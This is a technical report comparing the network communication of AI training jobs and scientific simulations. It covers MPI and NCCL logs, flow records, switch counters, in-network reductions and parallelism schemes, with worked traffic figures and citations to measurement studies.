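| Code | Subject | Most partners | Average partners | Point-to-point calls | Reduce and all-reduce calls |
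|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cactus | general relativity | 6 | 5 | 98.0% | 0.5% |
| LBCFD | fluid flow | 6 | 6 | 99.8% | 0.02% |
| GTC | fusion plasma | 10 | 4 | 40.8% | 11.7% |
| SuperLU | systems of equations | 30 | 30 | 81.0% | 1.9% |
| MADbench | cosmology | 44 | 39 | 66.5% | 13.6% |
| BBeam3D | particle beams | 66 | 66 | 99.2% | 0.5% |
| PMEMD | molecular dynamics | 255 | 55 | 97.7% | 0.7% |
| PARATEC | materials | 255 | 255 | 99.8% | 0% |

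Only the first three have the small number of partners expected from halo exchange. Cactus averages five because blocks at the edge of its grid have no neighbor on one side. GTC divides its ring-shaped plasma into sections along one dimension, so ranks mainly pass particles to the two adjacent sections. Several ranks also share the particles within each section. Most of the others communicate more widely because of Fourier transforms and matrix solvers.

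The percentages in the table make collectives look rarer than they are because they are shares of calls. One point-to-point message can involve separate calls to send, receive and wait for completion, while an all-reduce usually takes one call on each rank.

Nansamba, Namugwanya and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Caliper and Benchpark to Analyze MPI Communication Patterns*, marked the halo exchanges in the source code of three programs and recorded the messages inside them. They ran the programs on two machines, Tioga, which has eight AMD GPUs per server, and Dane, which has only CPUs. On both machines, in Kripke, which simulates particles such as neutrons passing through matter, ranks at the corners of the grid exchanged data with three other ranks, and ranks in the middle with six.

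Kripke's messages averaged about 87 KB with 8 ranks on Tioga, a GPU system, and 22 KB with 64 ranks on Dane, a CPU system. The researchers list the same grid size for both runs. If that is the size of the whole grid, each GPU rank had eight times as many cells and four times as much face area, which matches the fourfold difference in message size. GPU simulations tend to have fewer, larger blocks than CPU simulations, so their messages should be larger too.

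Stencil programs often deliberately combine boundary data into a few large point-to-point messages because networks handle those more efficiently, according to Barrett, Vaughan and Heroux's description of miniGhost, a small test program for halo exchange. Kripke's largest message on Tioga was 33.6 MB, more than PyTorch's default 25 MB gradient bucket. A large message is therefore a sign of training only if it belongs to a collective.

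AMG2023, another of the three programs, solves systems of equations by multigrid, a method that works on progressively coarser copies of the grid. On the fine grids, ranks exchanged most of the data with a few neighbors. With 512 ranks on Dane, some coarse levels involved more than 100 partners per rank but very little data. The number of partners grew more slowly on Tioga, which Nansamba and colleagues attribute to the GPU system and software. But the Tioga runs stopped at 64 ranks, so no rank there could have had 100 partners.

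It isn't clear whether simulations spend a larger share of their run time communicating on GPUs than on CPUs. In *Accelerating phase-field simulations on exascale computing systems for faster-than-real-time precipitate aging predictions* (2026), a materials code spent less than 8 percent of its time in MPI on CPUs. On GPUs, the MPI time fell by about half, but the computation sped up more, so MPI's share of the run time rose. Kripke, however, spent a smaller share of its time communicating on Tioga, which has GPUs, than on Dane, which has only CPUs.

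### Why a simulation needs all-reduces

A halo exchange gives a rank data only from its neighbors, but some values, such as the length of the next time step, depend on the whole grid. In many fluid simulations, a step is stable only if nothing travels farther than about one cell during it, so the fastest flow anywhere in the grid limits the step. Each rank computes the longest step that its own cells allow, and an all-reduce finds the smallest of these values. Its buffer holds one 8-byte number. Users also track totals such as energy or mass to check that a run is still sound, and these too need only a few numbers from each rank.

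Iterative solvers make many more of these calls. In an implicit method, each new value depends on its neighbors' new values, so the program has to solve a system of equations Ax = b with one unknown or more per cell. Conjugate gradients, a standard method, improves a guess x step by step. It keeps track of the remaining error r = b − Ax and a search direction p, and one iteration computes

- α = (r·r) / (p·Ap)
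- x ← x + αp
- r′ = r − αAp
- β = (r′·r′) / (r·r)
- p ← r′ + βp

and then uses r′ as the new r. On a grid, computing Ap means applying a stencil to p, which takes a halo exchange. The dots are dot products: multiply two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Each rank can do this for its own cells, but the total needs an all-reduce of 8 bytes. The product r·r is left over from the previous iteration, so the basic method makes two all-reduces per iteration. The second also tells the program whether the error is small enough to stop.

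With one 8-byte unknown per cell, a block of the reference job would send 12.6 MB to its neighbors in each iteration and contribute 16 bytes to all-reduces, a ratio of nearly 800,000 to one. If a time step takes 100 iterations, a log would contain 200 tiny all-reduces per step.

Tiny all-reduces can still take a lot of time. *Aurora* (2025), which describes the supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory, reports 60.5 microseconds for an 8-byte all-reduce from GPU memory across 8,192 servers. It also reports 23 GB/s through one network card, fast enough to move 1.4 MB in the same time. For blocks 512 cells wide, the halo of one solver iteration would take about 550 microseconds at that speed, and the two all-reduces would take about 120. For blocks 64 cells wide, the halo would take under 10 microseconds plus startup delays, while the all-reduces would still take about 120. With the smaller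 blocks, a time profile could make the simulation look as if it mostly does all-reduces, even though nearly all its data goes to neighbors.

### What two years of jobs on Mira looked like

In *Characterization of MPI Usage on a Production Supercomputer*, Chunduri, Parker and colleagues (2018) analyzed logs of 86,490 jobs from 2016 and 2017 on Mira, an earlier Argonne supercomputer with 786,432 processor cores. A small library had recorded the number of calls, the bytes and the time for each MPI operation.

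The paper reports that collectives took 66 percent of all MPI time, although its breakdown by operation adds up to about 60 percent. All-reduce took the most, at 19.4 percent of MPI time. Broadcast, in which one rank sends the same data to all others, was second, and barrier, which makes ranks wait for one another and carries no data, was third. More than half of the 64 programs spent most of their communication time in collectives. Only five spent most of it in point-to-point operations, and these were codes with regular nearest-neighbor exchange. Almost half of the jobs made no point-to-point calls.

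These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that simulations mostly exchange boundary data, partly because the figures measure time. The log can't separate the time an all-reduce spends moving data from the time a rank spends waiting for slower ranks. If one rank has 10 percent more work than the others, the others wait for it at the next collective, and the log includes that wait in communication time.

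The most used operation on Mira, by both number of calls and time, was an all-reduce of at most 256 bytes. Kamil and colleagues also recorded small collective messages, and Vetter and Mueller's 2003 study noted collectives with very small amounts of data across a diverse set of codes. *Characterization of the Communication Patterns of Scientific Applications on Blue Gene/P* (2011) describes the same pairing of simple stencils and small all-reduces on the generation before Mira. Chunduri and colleagues found small reductions in about 85 percent of jobs on Cetus, a smaller machine where Argonne's users developed and tuned their programs.

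But nearly 20 percent of the Mira jobs, about 17,000, used all-reduces of 512 KB or more, which surprised the researchers. The sample included only 64 programs, so a few popular ones could account for most of these jobs. The listed programs are mainly simulations in physics, chemistry and engineering. Quantum chemistry is one plausible source of these large all-reduces, because in some of its methods every rank computes part of a large matrix and the ranks then add the parts together. A matrix with 5,000 rows and columns of 8-byte numbers takes up 200 MB, as much as many gradient messages.

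But the Mira sizes are averages. The library stored only total bytes and number of calls, so Chunduri and colleagues divided bytes by calls for each job. A job with 999 all-reduces of 8 bytes and one of 600 MB would average about 600 KB, a size it never used. A job with a million all-reduces of 8 bytes and one of 100 MB would average 108 bytes and be counted among the small ones. In *Evaluating MPI resource usage summary statistics*, Ferreira and Levy tested this kind of summary on traces of several MPI programs and found that the mean may represent message sizes poorly and that the median or the most common value is often better.

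The logs also cover only 23 percent of the machine's core-hours. A job produced a log only if it finished without error, and 47 of the 110 programs that used the most time have no logs. Chunduri and colleagues argue that the logged jobs resemble the rest in size and run time, which is reassuring but doesn't show that the missing programs communicate the same way.

Even with these gaps, the presence of an all-reduce is almost useless as a sign of training, because it was the most used collective on a machine that mostly ran simulations. Its size is much more informative, since a time-step check or dot product sends 8 bytes, while a PyTorch bucket has 25 MB by default. The cutoff has to be chosen carefully. Flagging every job with an average size of 512 KB or more would have caught nearly a fifth of the logged Mira jobs, though a cutoff near 25 MB would presumably catch fewer.

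The share of a job's bytes that all-reduces carry may be a better measure than any single cutoff. In the reference simulation, one 8-byte all-reduce per step carries about one byte in eight million. In the translation model that Soytürk and colleagues profiled, all-reduces carried more than 99 percent of the bytes. A quantum chemistry code that sums large matrices could still have a high share. A sharded training job would have a low share unless the measure also counted reduce-scatter and all-gather.

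There is little recent evidence on how much simulations use collectives, because GPU studies concentrate on halo exchange or on the speed of single operations. For example, *Scaling MPI Applications on Aurora* (2025) times all-reduces of many sizes on up to 2,048 servers but does not measure how often simulations use each size. In *ATLAHS*, Shen, Bonato and colleagues (2025) released traces of both MPI simulations and NCCL training jobs in a common format, so researchers could now compare all-reduce sizes in the two call by call.

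## What library logs, flow records and switch counters each reveal

Buffer sizes and partner counts help distinguish training from simulation, but not every kind of record contains them. A communication library's log lists each operation's name and buffer size. A flow record from a switch contains two addresses and a byte count but not the operation, and a port counter contains only a running total. The two reference jobs, each on 64 GPUs in eight servers, are easy to tell apart from a library log but much harder from a port counter.

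### Profiles of MPI calls

MPI gives each of its functions a second name, so a tool can substitute its own version, which records the details of a call and then calls the real function by its second name. The tool can keep a trace, with an entry for every call, or a profile, with running totals for each kind of call.

IPM, a profiler for MPI programs, groups calls by program region, MPI function, partner rank and buffer size. For each combination, it stores the number of calls and their total, shortest and longest times. An 8-byte all-reduce and a 25 MB all-reduce therefore get separate entries.

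The table shows what such a profile would hold after an hour. Rank 21 of the simulation has neighbors on all six sides, and the simulation is assumed to make one 8-byte all-reduce per step. The training job uses PyTorch's default 25 MB buckets and would call NCCL. IPM's MPI records don't cover NCCL calls, but some NCCL tools keep the same kind of totals.

| Job | Operation | Partner | Buffer size | Calls in an hour |
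|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | send | ranks 5, 17, 20, 22, 25 and 37 | 10.5 MB | 720,000 to each |
| Simulation | all-reduce | – | 8 bytes | 720,000 |
| Training | all-reduce | – | 25 MB | about 305,000 |

Nobody would need a classifier to tell these two jobs apart.

The Mira logs can't be used to rebuild a communication matrix. Autoperf, the library that produced them, keeps only one set of totals per MPI function, so it combines the traffic to the simulation's six partners into one entry of 4.3 million sends and 45 TB. It also writes out data from only four ranks: rank 0 and the ranks with the highest, lowest and near-average MPI time.

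In return, Autoperf adds almost no overhead. Chunduri and colleagues measured a delay of less than 0.2 microseconds per call for small messages and no noticeable delay for messages of 512 bytes or more. Three scientific programs on 256 servers slowed by less than 0.05 percent. Even if every call in the reference simulation were delayed by the full 0.2 microseconds, six sends, six receives and an all-reduce would add only 2.6 microseconds to a 5,000-microsecond step.

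Other MPI tools add nearly as little overhead. Hunold, Ajanohoun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overhead Analysis of MPI Profiling and Tracing Tools*, ran six of them on five small scientific programs with up to 1,024 processes. The slowdown was less than 5 percent in nearly every case, below the 5 to 10 percent they had expected. Storage is a bigger problem for tracing than slowdown. In a stress test of only collective calls, the researchers gave up on one tracer after 45 minutes, when its file had reached 130 GB. A computing center could reasonably leave a profiler on for every job, but probably not a full tracer.

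### Logs of NCCL calls

NCCL has had a profiler interface since version 2.23. NVIDIA's profiler, Inspector, writes a structured record for each operation it captures. NVIDIA's *Enhancing Communication Observability of AI Workloads with NCCL Inspector* shows the record of an all-reduce that moved 17.2 GB among eight ranks on one server in 62 milliseconds. The record also includes the server's name, the communicator and a sequence number, but it does not identify a partner rank.

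The numbers of ranks and servers show which links the data used. If all ranks are on one server, the traffic stayed inside it, and if there are as many servers as ranks, every transfer crossed the network. Jia, Das and colleagues (2026) sort Inspector's records this way in *NIXT*. They logged the training of two language models from NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 family on up to 2,048 GPUs, with an overhead of less than 2 percent. The largest log was 17.7 GB.

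In that log, from a model with 340 billion parameters, reduce-scatter and all-gather accounted for 99.7 percent of the bytes. All-reduce and broadcast together made up less than 0.4 percent, so a search for large all-reduces would have missed nearly all of the traffic. A search for repeated transfer sizes would have worked much better, because each group of GPUs reused a few fixed sizes. The main data-parallel transfers between servers were 13 to 27 MB.

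The logs can have gaps. Laso, Salimi Beni and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did My NCCL Calls Go?*, tested three NCCL profilers on eight GPUs and found that Inspector recorded only about two thirds of the calls. Inspector writes its records at intervals, and new records can overwrite older ones before it has written them. When the researchers trained an image classifier on 16 GPUs, Inspector recorded every all-reduce but only 65 percent of the broadcasts. CoMMA, a Google tool that follows one process per server, recorded a quarter of the all-reduces. The researchers' own tool, ncclsee, recorded every call in both tests.

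An analyst who has only a quarter of the calls can still recognize a training job whose messages all have the same few sizes, but can't measure how much data the job sent without knowing what share of the calls is missing.

A bigger weakness is that the user controls the log. In NVIDIA's example, the user turns Inspector on with a few settings in the script that starts the job, so a user with something to hide could leave them out. *NCCLbpf* (2026) reports that bugs in Inspector have crashed production training jobs, which gives operators reason for caution too. *SysOM-AI* (2026) describes a monitoring system that instead intercepts calls at the boundary of the NCCL library and works the same way with any training framework. But it relies on the memory layout of particular NCCL versions to identify the group of GPUs behind a call, so its developers have to update it when that layout changes.

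Some programs bypass both MPI and NCCL, including the version of GROMACS with GPU-initiated transfers. *SigmaTrace* (2026) presents a tracer for such programs. It redirects the memory operations a GPU uses to instruct the network card, records them and then repeats them to the card. It also hooks into the software beneath the communication libraries, so it can log transfers whichever library a program uses. At that level, however, the log contains individual network operations rather than a call labelled "all-reduce".

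### Flow records, and why a ring resembles a stack of slabs

Flow records come from the network, so collecting them doesn't require the user's cooperation. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a common method, in which switches copy the relevant parts of packets to a separate server. The resulting records list each flow's start time, duration, size, source and destination addresses, and the switches along its path. If every GPU has its own network card, the addresses identify individual GPUs.

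If these records included every transfer, even those inside servers, a ring all-reduce over 64 GPUs would fill 64 of the 4,032 possible cells in the communication matrix. Of these, 63 would form a line beside the diagonal, and the other would be in the corner, where rank 63 sends to rank 0.

In the reference simulation, the block at position (x, y, z) belongs to rank x + 4y + 16z, with each coordinate running from 0 to 3. A step along x changes the rank by 1, along y by 4 and along z by 16, so the matrix has lines at those distances on both sides of the diagonal. Opposite sides of the grid connect, so blocks at the edges add shorter lines at distances 3, 12 and 48. In total, 384 cells are filled.

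If the user instead cuts the same grid into 64 slabs, each rank exchanges data only with the ranks before and after it. The lines at 4 and 16 disappear, leaving only the ring's line and its mirror image.

Switches carry only the traffic between servers. With eight ranks per server in numerical order, the three jobs look like this, where each row is a sending server and each column a receiving one:

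```
 ring all-reduce       64 slabs         4 x 4 x 4 blocks

. # . . . . . .    . # . . . . . #    . # # . . . # .
. . # . . . . .    # . # . . . . .    # . . # . . . #
. . . # . . . .    . # . # . . . .    # . . # # . . .
. . . . # . . .    . . # . # . . .    . # # . . # . .
. . . . . # . .    . . . # . # . .    . . # . . # # .
. . . . . . # .    . . . . # . # .    . . . # # . . #
. . . . . . . #    . . . . . # . #    # . . . # . . #
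# . . . . . . .    # . . . . . # .    . # . . . # # .
```

The blocks are easy to recognize, but the ring differs from the slabs only in that its data moves in one direction instead of two. A matrix that merges the two directions, like those of Kamil and colleagues, would be identical for both patterns. Training software could also run a second ring in the opposite direction, which would fill the same cells as the slabs.

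Larger jobs use rings too. *ChipLight* (Bai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) simulated the training of large language models with ring collectives and found that each device typically communicated with only a few devices adjacent to it in a ring. The paper treats this as an opportunity to build cheaper networks. It also means that a short list of partners is no evidence that a job is a scientific simulation.

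The quantities in the table still differ. They are based on the assumption that the slabs, which have as many cells as the blocks, also take 5 milliseconds per step.

| | Ring all-reduce | 64 slabs | 4 × 4 × 4 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs each GPU sends to | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Servers each server sends to | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Sent to each of those servers per step | 27.6 GB | 168 MB | 84 MB |
| Length of a step | 6.6 s | 5 ms | 5 ms |

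The number of partners is more reliable than the lines. An observer has network addresses instead of rank numbers, and sorting the addresses in the wrong order would scatter the lines but leave the number of partners unchanged. Counting servers is safer than counting network cards, because NCCL's channels can leave a server through different cards. NCCL can also split its traffic among several connections to balance the load, as Hu and colleagues explain, so one transfer may appear as several flows.

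The size of individual transfers can be misleading, because the ring cuts each 25 MB bucket into pieces of about 390 KB or less, while a simulation block sends each face as a single 10.5 MB message. The simulation may therefore have the larger messages on the wire, even though the all-reduces are larger in the library logs. The observer has to add up all the bytes between two pauses, and so has to decide what counts as a pause.

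The training job spreads 560 buckets over a 4.4-second backward pass, so it starts a new all-reduce about every 8 milliseconds. Each all-reduce sends 49 MB to the next server. Over a tenth of a second, this traffic looks much like that of a slab simulation sending 168 MB each way every 5 milliseconds. Only a longer record includes the forward pass, when the training job sends no gradients for 2.2 seconds. The simulation has no such gap unless it stops for something else, such as writing results to disk.

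### What a port counts

Port counters also omit the communication partner. According to NVIDIA's manual for its InfiniBand management software, each port counts data and packets sent and received, several kinds of error, and the time it had data to send but could not send it, which measures congestion. The manual labels the data counters "in bytes" but defines them in units of four bytes, so an analyst who reads the raw values as bytes would underestimate a model's size by a factor of four.

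InfiniBand can also count unicast traffic, which goes to one destination, separately from multicast, which goes to several. Reading these counts requires administrator rights, according to *Cross-layer Visualization and Profiling of Network and I/O Communication for HPC Clusters* (2021). Ethernet ports likewise count bytes, packets, errors and dropped packets, as do the ports of Slingshot, HPE's Ethernet-based network for supercomputers such as Frontier. None of these counters records job names.

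The job's name has to come from the scheduler, the program that assigns servers to users. Its records show which servers a job had and when, and a wiring list matches each server to its switch ports. *ClusterRCA* (2025) describes a network fault-finding system that keeps such a list for every running application. An entry might match a network card on server 1 to port 18 of switch 1. Adding up the counters for the ports of all the job's servers gives the job's traffic, if no other job shares those servers.

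Links between switches carry the traffic of many jobs, so one job's pattern is harder to see in their counters. Suppose that one server from each reference job sends all its traffic through the same group of links. The simulation contributes a steady 50 GB/s, and the training job adds 6.3 GB/s during its backward pass and nothing during its forward pass. The total alternates between about 50 and 57 GB/s, and traffic from a few more jobs would hide that alternation. Adaptive routing, which Slingshot and many InfiniBand networks use, adds to the difficulty. The switches choose paths according to the current load, so a job's share of any one link can change from moment to moment.

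### How often someone reads the counter

A switch counter keeps a running total, so an observer can tell how much traffic passed between two readings but not when. To detect a repeating cycle, the observer needs more than two readings per cycle. The table shows outgoing traffic from one server in each reference job, in GB, with a reading every second. It assumes the training job sends its gradients at a steady rate throughout the backward pass.

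| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 3.8 | 0 | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| Simulation | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The training job's 6.6-second cycle is clearly visible. The simulation completes 200 steps between readings, so each step is only half a percent of the total and the traffic looks constant. An observer would need a reading at least every 2.5 milliseconds to detect the simulation's cycle, and more frequent readings to see the shape of a burst.

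Routine monitoring is much slower than either. By default, NVIDIA's InfiniBand software reads its main counters every 30 seconds and a larger set every 5 minutes. A 30-second interval covers about four and a half training steps. The average rate would lie between about 4.0 and 4.4 GB/s, depending on where the interval starts, and successive readings would falsely appear to rise and fall every 66 seconds. At 5 minutes, the variation shrinks to about 1 percent. The totals are still accurate, but a steady 4.2 GB/s could come from almost any program.

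Faster readings are technically possible. NVIDIA's *High Frequency Telemetry* explains how to set the interval in microseconds on some of its Ethernet switches. One reading per millisecond would give five per simulation step. Combining readings from different machines is harder at that speed because their clocks disagree. *EROICA* (2025), on diagnosing slow training jobs, puts the error at about 10 milliseconds, or two simulation steps, even with the usual method of synchronizing clocks over a network. Its system therefore compares the average and spread of each GPU's traffic, which don't depend on synchronized clocks.

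A slow cycle doesn't prove that a job is training, because a simulation that stopped every 1,300 steps to write results would repeat about every 6.5 seconds. Training can also have a fast cycle, since a small model can take many steps in one second. The interval between readings limits which cycles an observer can find, but an observer can't use it to tell what caused them.

### Recognizing jobs from counters

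Studies that recognize jobs from such totals report good results, though on easier problems than telling training from simulation. *Machine Learning Algorithms for Active Monitoring of High Performance Computing* (2020) used a cloud system's routine measurements of processor, disk and network activity to recognize three programs running on two servers. One program simulates particle transport, one is for fluid flow and one factors large numbers. The classifiers were right more than 90 percent of the time. This is weak evidence for what network counters could do in a center with hundreds of programs, because the classifiers had only three known programs to tell apart and also used processor and disk measurements.

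In *Unsupervised KPIs-Based Clustering of Jobs in HPC Data Centers*, Halawa, Díaz Redondo and Fernández Vilas (2023) come closer to isolating the network's contribution. They grouped jobs by their monitoring data, without telling the software what the jobs were, and compared the groups obtained from different measurements. Traffic at the servers' network interfaces produced the most compact and best separated groups, ahead of measurements such as processor and memory use. The groups have no labels, however, so someone still has to find out what the jobs in each one were doing.

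*A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD* (2018) describes a monitoring system that combines many kinds of measurement from large American research centers, including InfiniBand switch port counters and file-system traffic. The system usually identifies a program from the path of its file. For jobs it could not identify this way, an earlier machine-learning study reached better than 90 percent accuracy and found that 80 to 90 percent of them ran the users' own code, not a widely shared program under an unfamiliar name. Because the system collects several kinds of data, that accuracy can't be attributed to port counters alone.

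### Traffic that never reaches a switch

Switch records omit seven eighths of the reference training job's bytes and half of the simulation's, because that traffic stays inside servers. The simulation's missing half includes the whole line at distance 1, since each row of four blocks along x fits inside one server. If NVLink connected all 64 GPUs in one rack, both jobs could run for weeks while the network's port counters recorded almost nothing except file transfers and control messages.

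The share of traffic missing from switch counters depends heavily on how the user splits the model. In the 340-billion-parameter job that Jia and colleagues logged, groups of GPUs within a single server accounted for 29.6 percent of the bytes. Groups with one GPU per server accounted for the other 70.4 percent, and nearly all of their traffic has to cross the network. In the language-model runs of *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training*, tensor parallelism produced more than 99 percent of the volume, and engineers normally keep that traffic inside servers. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Inspector logs buffer sizes and records only a sample of calls. Even so, multiplying switch traffic by a standard factor is not a sound way to estimate the total.

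On some servers with several processors, NCCL may send data between two GPUs in the same server through two network cards, because that path is faster than the link between the processors. This traffic would appear at the cards' ports even though it isn't going to another server.

### Sums computed in the switches

Some InfiniBand switches can do the additions of an all-reduce themselves, using a technology called SHARP. *Scalable MPI Collectives using SHARP*, by Ramesh, Kandadi Suresh and colleagues, describes the steps. The processes on each server first combine their data, and one of them sends the result to a switch. That switch adds up what it receives from the servers below it and passes a single sum up a tree of switches. The switch at the top completes the total and sends it back down the tree to every server.

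The ring's line disappears from the flow records because the servers now send data to points inside the network instead of to one another. An observer could still recognize the servers as a group from the equal amounts they repeatedly send up the same tree, but only if the records include those points and the observer knows what they are.

SHARP also changes the traffic volume. In the reference training job, each server would send its 14 GB sum up once and receive 14 GB back, compared with 27.6 GB in each direction for a ring. An observer at the ports who assumed a ring would halve the 14 GB and conclude that the gradient was 7 GB. From byte totals alone, a 7-billion-parameter model with SHARP looks the same as a 3.5-billion-parameter model with a ring.

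How often this happens in training is uncertain. SHARP's clearest gains are for small messages. Ramesh and colleagues tested messages only up to 2,048 bytes and found that SHARP made all-reduces up to 5.1 times faster on 7,861 servers of the Frontera supercomputer. They note that SHARP has performance problems with larger messages, which software must handle carefully. The tiny all-reduces of simulations are therefore the most natural use, and moving them into the switches would leave a cleaner pattern of halo exchange between the servers. But NCCL also supports reductions in the network, so an observer can't rule them out for gradients.

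If multicast counters show regular traffic at all of a job's ports, the switches may be doing the sums, although other programs use multicast too. *Towards A Data Centric System Architecture* introduced a version of SHARP that distributes the finished sum by multicast, which cut the time of an 8-byte all-reduce on 128 servers by 16 percent. A library log doesn't depend on where the additions take place, because the program makes the same all-reduce call with the same buffer size either way.

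## Training traffic that is not all-reduce

For the largest models, engineers usually split the computation as well as the training examples, and each way of splitting it creates traffic beyond the gradient sum. Most of this extra traffic is activations, the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next. Gradient traffic grows with the number of parameters and activation traffic with the number of tokens, so which is larger depends on the job.

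### Pipeline parallelism

Pipeline parallelism places consecutive groups of layers, called stages, on different GPUs. If a model has 32 layers and four stages, the first GPU computes layers 1 to 8 and sends the activations to the second GPU, which computes layers 9 to 16, and so on. In the backward pass, each stage sends gradients to the stage before it. These gradients have one number per activation and are separate from the weight gradients that data-parallel copies sum.

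A transfer's size is the number of tokens times the model's width (how many numbers represent each token) times the bytes per number. Avesani and colleagues calculate it for 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens and a width of 768. At 2 bytes per number, 50 MB crosses each boundary between stages in the forward pass, and another 50 MB crosses in the other direction in the backward pass.

If the GPUs passed on whole batches, only one stage could work at a time. Training software therefore splits each batch into micro-batches and sends them through one after another, which makes the messages smaller but leaves the total traffic unchanged. Some GPUs still wait while the pipeline fills and empties. With p stages and m micro-batches, *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* gives the idle share of a step as about (p − 1)/(p − 1 + m), or 27 percent for four stages and eight micro-batches.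 Interleaving gives each GPU v smaller groups of layers from different parts of the model. This divides the idle share by v but multiplies the pipeline traffic by v. The last GPU also has to send activations to the first, so the traffic forms a ring instead of a chain.

Pipeline traffic forms a line on each side of the main diagonal of a communication matrix, as does traffic from a simulation cut into slabs. The two also look alike in the library log, since both use point-to-point messages of fixed size between fixed partners. Their timing differs, because neighboring slabs swap boundary data at about the same moment, while the gradient for a micro-batch returns only after all the later stages have processed it. This delay is hard to notice in the middle of a step, when other micro-batches are moving in both directions.

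Pipelining also staggers the gradient sum, because the last stage finishes its backward pass first. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) model a 7-billion-parameter job on 16 GPUs in four groups in *Beyond Traffic Matrix*. In their model, the first group sends pipeline transfers in rectangular bursts of up to 100 GB/s. Its gradient traffic peaks at 200 GB/s and changes in steps as different stages start and finish.

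### Tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism splits the matrix multiplications inside each layer. Every GPU in the group computes a partial result for the same tokens, and an all-reduce adds the results together. Each layer usually needs two all-reduces in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, plus two more if the GPUs recompute activations to save memory. A log of such a job contains many all-reduces that do not sum weight gradients. According to AMD, software may also use all-gather and reduce-scatter for this purpose, which sharded data parallelism also uses.

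Avesani and colleagues apply tensor parallelism to the same small model on eight GPUs. Each all-reduce handles 50 MB, and a new one starts every 1.5 milliseconds in the forward pass and every 3 milliseconds in the backward pass. The model's 12 layers require 48 all-reduces per batch. Over the two batches of one training step, the GPUs all-reduce 4.8 GB, compared with a single 256 MB gradient sum in the data-parallel version.

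The GPUs usually can't continue until each sum arrives, so a slow connection would delay every layer. Engineers therefore keep tensor-parallel groups within a server or another set of GPUs with very fast links.

### Experts and long sequences

A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of its layers with sets of smaller networks, called experts. A gate network chooses one or two experts for each token. Under expert parallelism the experts are on different GPUs, so one all-to-all sends the tokens to their experts and another returns the results. The backward pass has two more all-to-alls.

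The amount of data each pair of GPUs exchanges depends on the input, but it follows a pattern. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* measured a 1.3-billion-parameter model in which the second all-to-all reversed the flows of the first and the backward pass repeated both, so the first exchange was enough to predict the other three. Over the first 500 steps, traffic became more even between pairs because the gate learned to spread tokens across the experts. The average volume also rose as the gate chose two experts for more of the tokens.

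In *Rail-only*, Wang, Ghobadi and colleagues (2023) calculated the traffic of a model with 128 experts on 128 GPUs. They assumed that tokens spread evenly, which gives a full traffic matrix with equal entries. Simulations that use Fourier transforms can fill the matrix in the same way, but the amounts usually stay fixed from step to step.

Splitting a long sequence across GPUs causes a different exchange. In a language model's attention, each token compares its query with the keys of other tokens and then combines their values. If engineers cut a sequence into blocks because it is too long for one GPU, every GPU needs the keys and values from all the other blocks. *ShardTensor* (Adams, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) uses ring attention, in which each GPU keeps its own queries and passes keys and values to the next GPU while it computes. With eight GPUs, seven passes bring every block to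 every GPU.

For example, suppose eight GPUs split a sequence of 131,072 tokens, and each token has a key and a value of 4,096 two-byte numbers each. One block of keys and values is 268 MB, and each GPU sends 1.9 GB per layer in the forward pass. In the communication matrix, this traffic appears on the same line beside the diagonal as a ring all-reduce. An analyst could distinguish the two using the library log, because ring attention typically uses sends and receives.

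### A matrix for 32 GPUs

Large jobs combine several of these methods. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* describes a job on four servers with eight GPUs each. The job has four pipeline stages, one per server, with tensor groups of two GPUs and data groups of four. It trains four copies of the model, and each copy occupies eight GPUs, two from each server.

The drawing shows the traffic inside the first server, with senders as rows. T marks tensor traffic and D marks the gradient sum, assuming each data group uses a ring.

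```
        0 1 2 3 4 5 6 7

    0   . T D . . . . .
    1   T . . D . . . .
    2   . . . T D . . .
    3   . . T . . D . .
    4   . . . . . T D .
    5   . . . . T . . D
    6   D . . . . . . T
    7   . D . . . . T .
```

The other three servers have the same pattern. Pipeline traffic connects each GPU with the GPUs 8 places before and after it, so GPU 10 exchanges data with GPUs 2 and 18. The first and last stages also combine gradients for the embedding table, which links tokens to the numbers that represent them. This adds a little traffic between GPUs 24 places apart. Between servers, with P for pipeline and E for embedding traffic, the matrix is:

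```
        0 1 2 3

    0   . P . E
    1   P . P .
    2   . P . P
    3   E . P .
```

Tensor traffic fills 32 of the 992 possible cells in the full matrix, the gradient rings fill another 32, the pipeline 48 and the embedding exchange 16, leaving 87 percent of the cells empty.

The traffic matrix between servers has the same shape as that of a slab simulation whose opposite ends connect. Apart from the small embedding exchange, the gradient sum takes place inside the servers, so switch records would show almost no all-reduce traffic from the training job. The job would do the same arithmetic if the user instead placed each full copy of the model in one server, but the pipeline traffic would then stay inside the servers and the switches would carry only the gradient rings.

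The figures below assume that the job trains the 7-billion-parameter reference model, with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and 4 million tokens per step. The second column is for the same split on 1,024 GPUs, which makes 128 copies of the model.

| Per step | 32 GPUs | 1,024 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the model | 4 | 128 |
| Tokens per copy | 1 million | 31,250 |
| Tensor traffic sent per GPU | 262 GB | 8.2 GB |
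| Pipeline traffic sent per GPU, average | 12.3 GB | 0.38 GB |
| Gradient traffic sent per GPU | 2.6 GB | 3.5 GB |
| Tensor share of all bytes | 95% | 68% |
| Gradient traffic ÷ pipeline traffic | 0.2 | 9 |

Each GPU holds an eighth of the weights, so its gradients take up 1.75 GB however many tokens it processes, but tensor and pipeline traffic shrink as the tokens per copy decrease. The pipeline sends almost five times as much data as the gradient sum in the small job and a ninth as much in the large one. They would send equal amounts with about 15 copies of the model, or roughly 267,000 tokens per copy.

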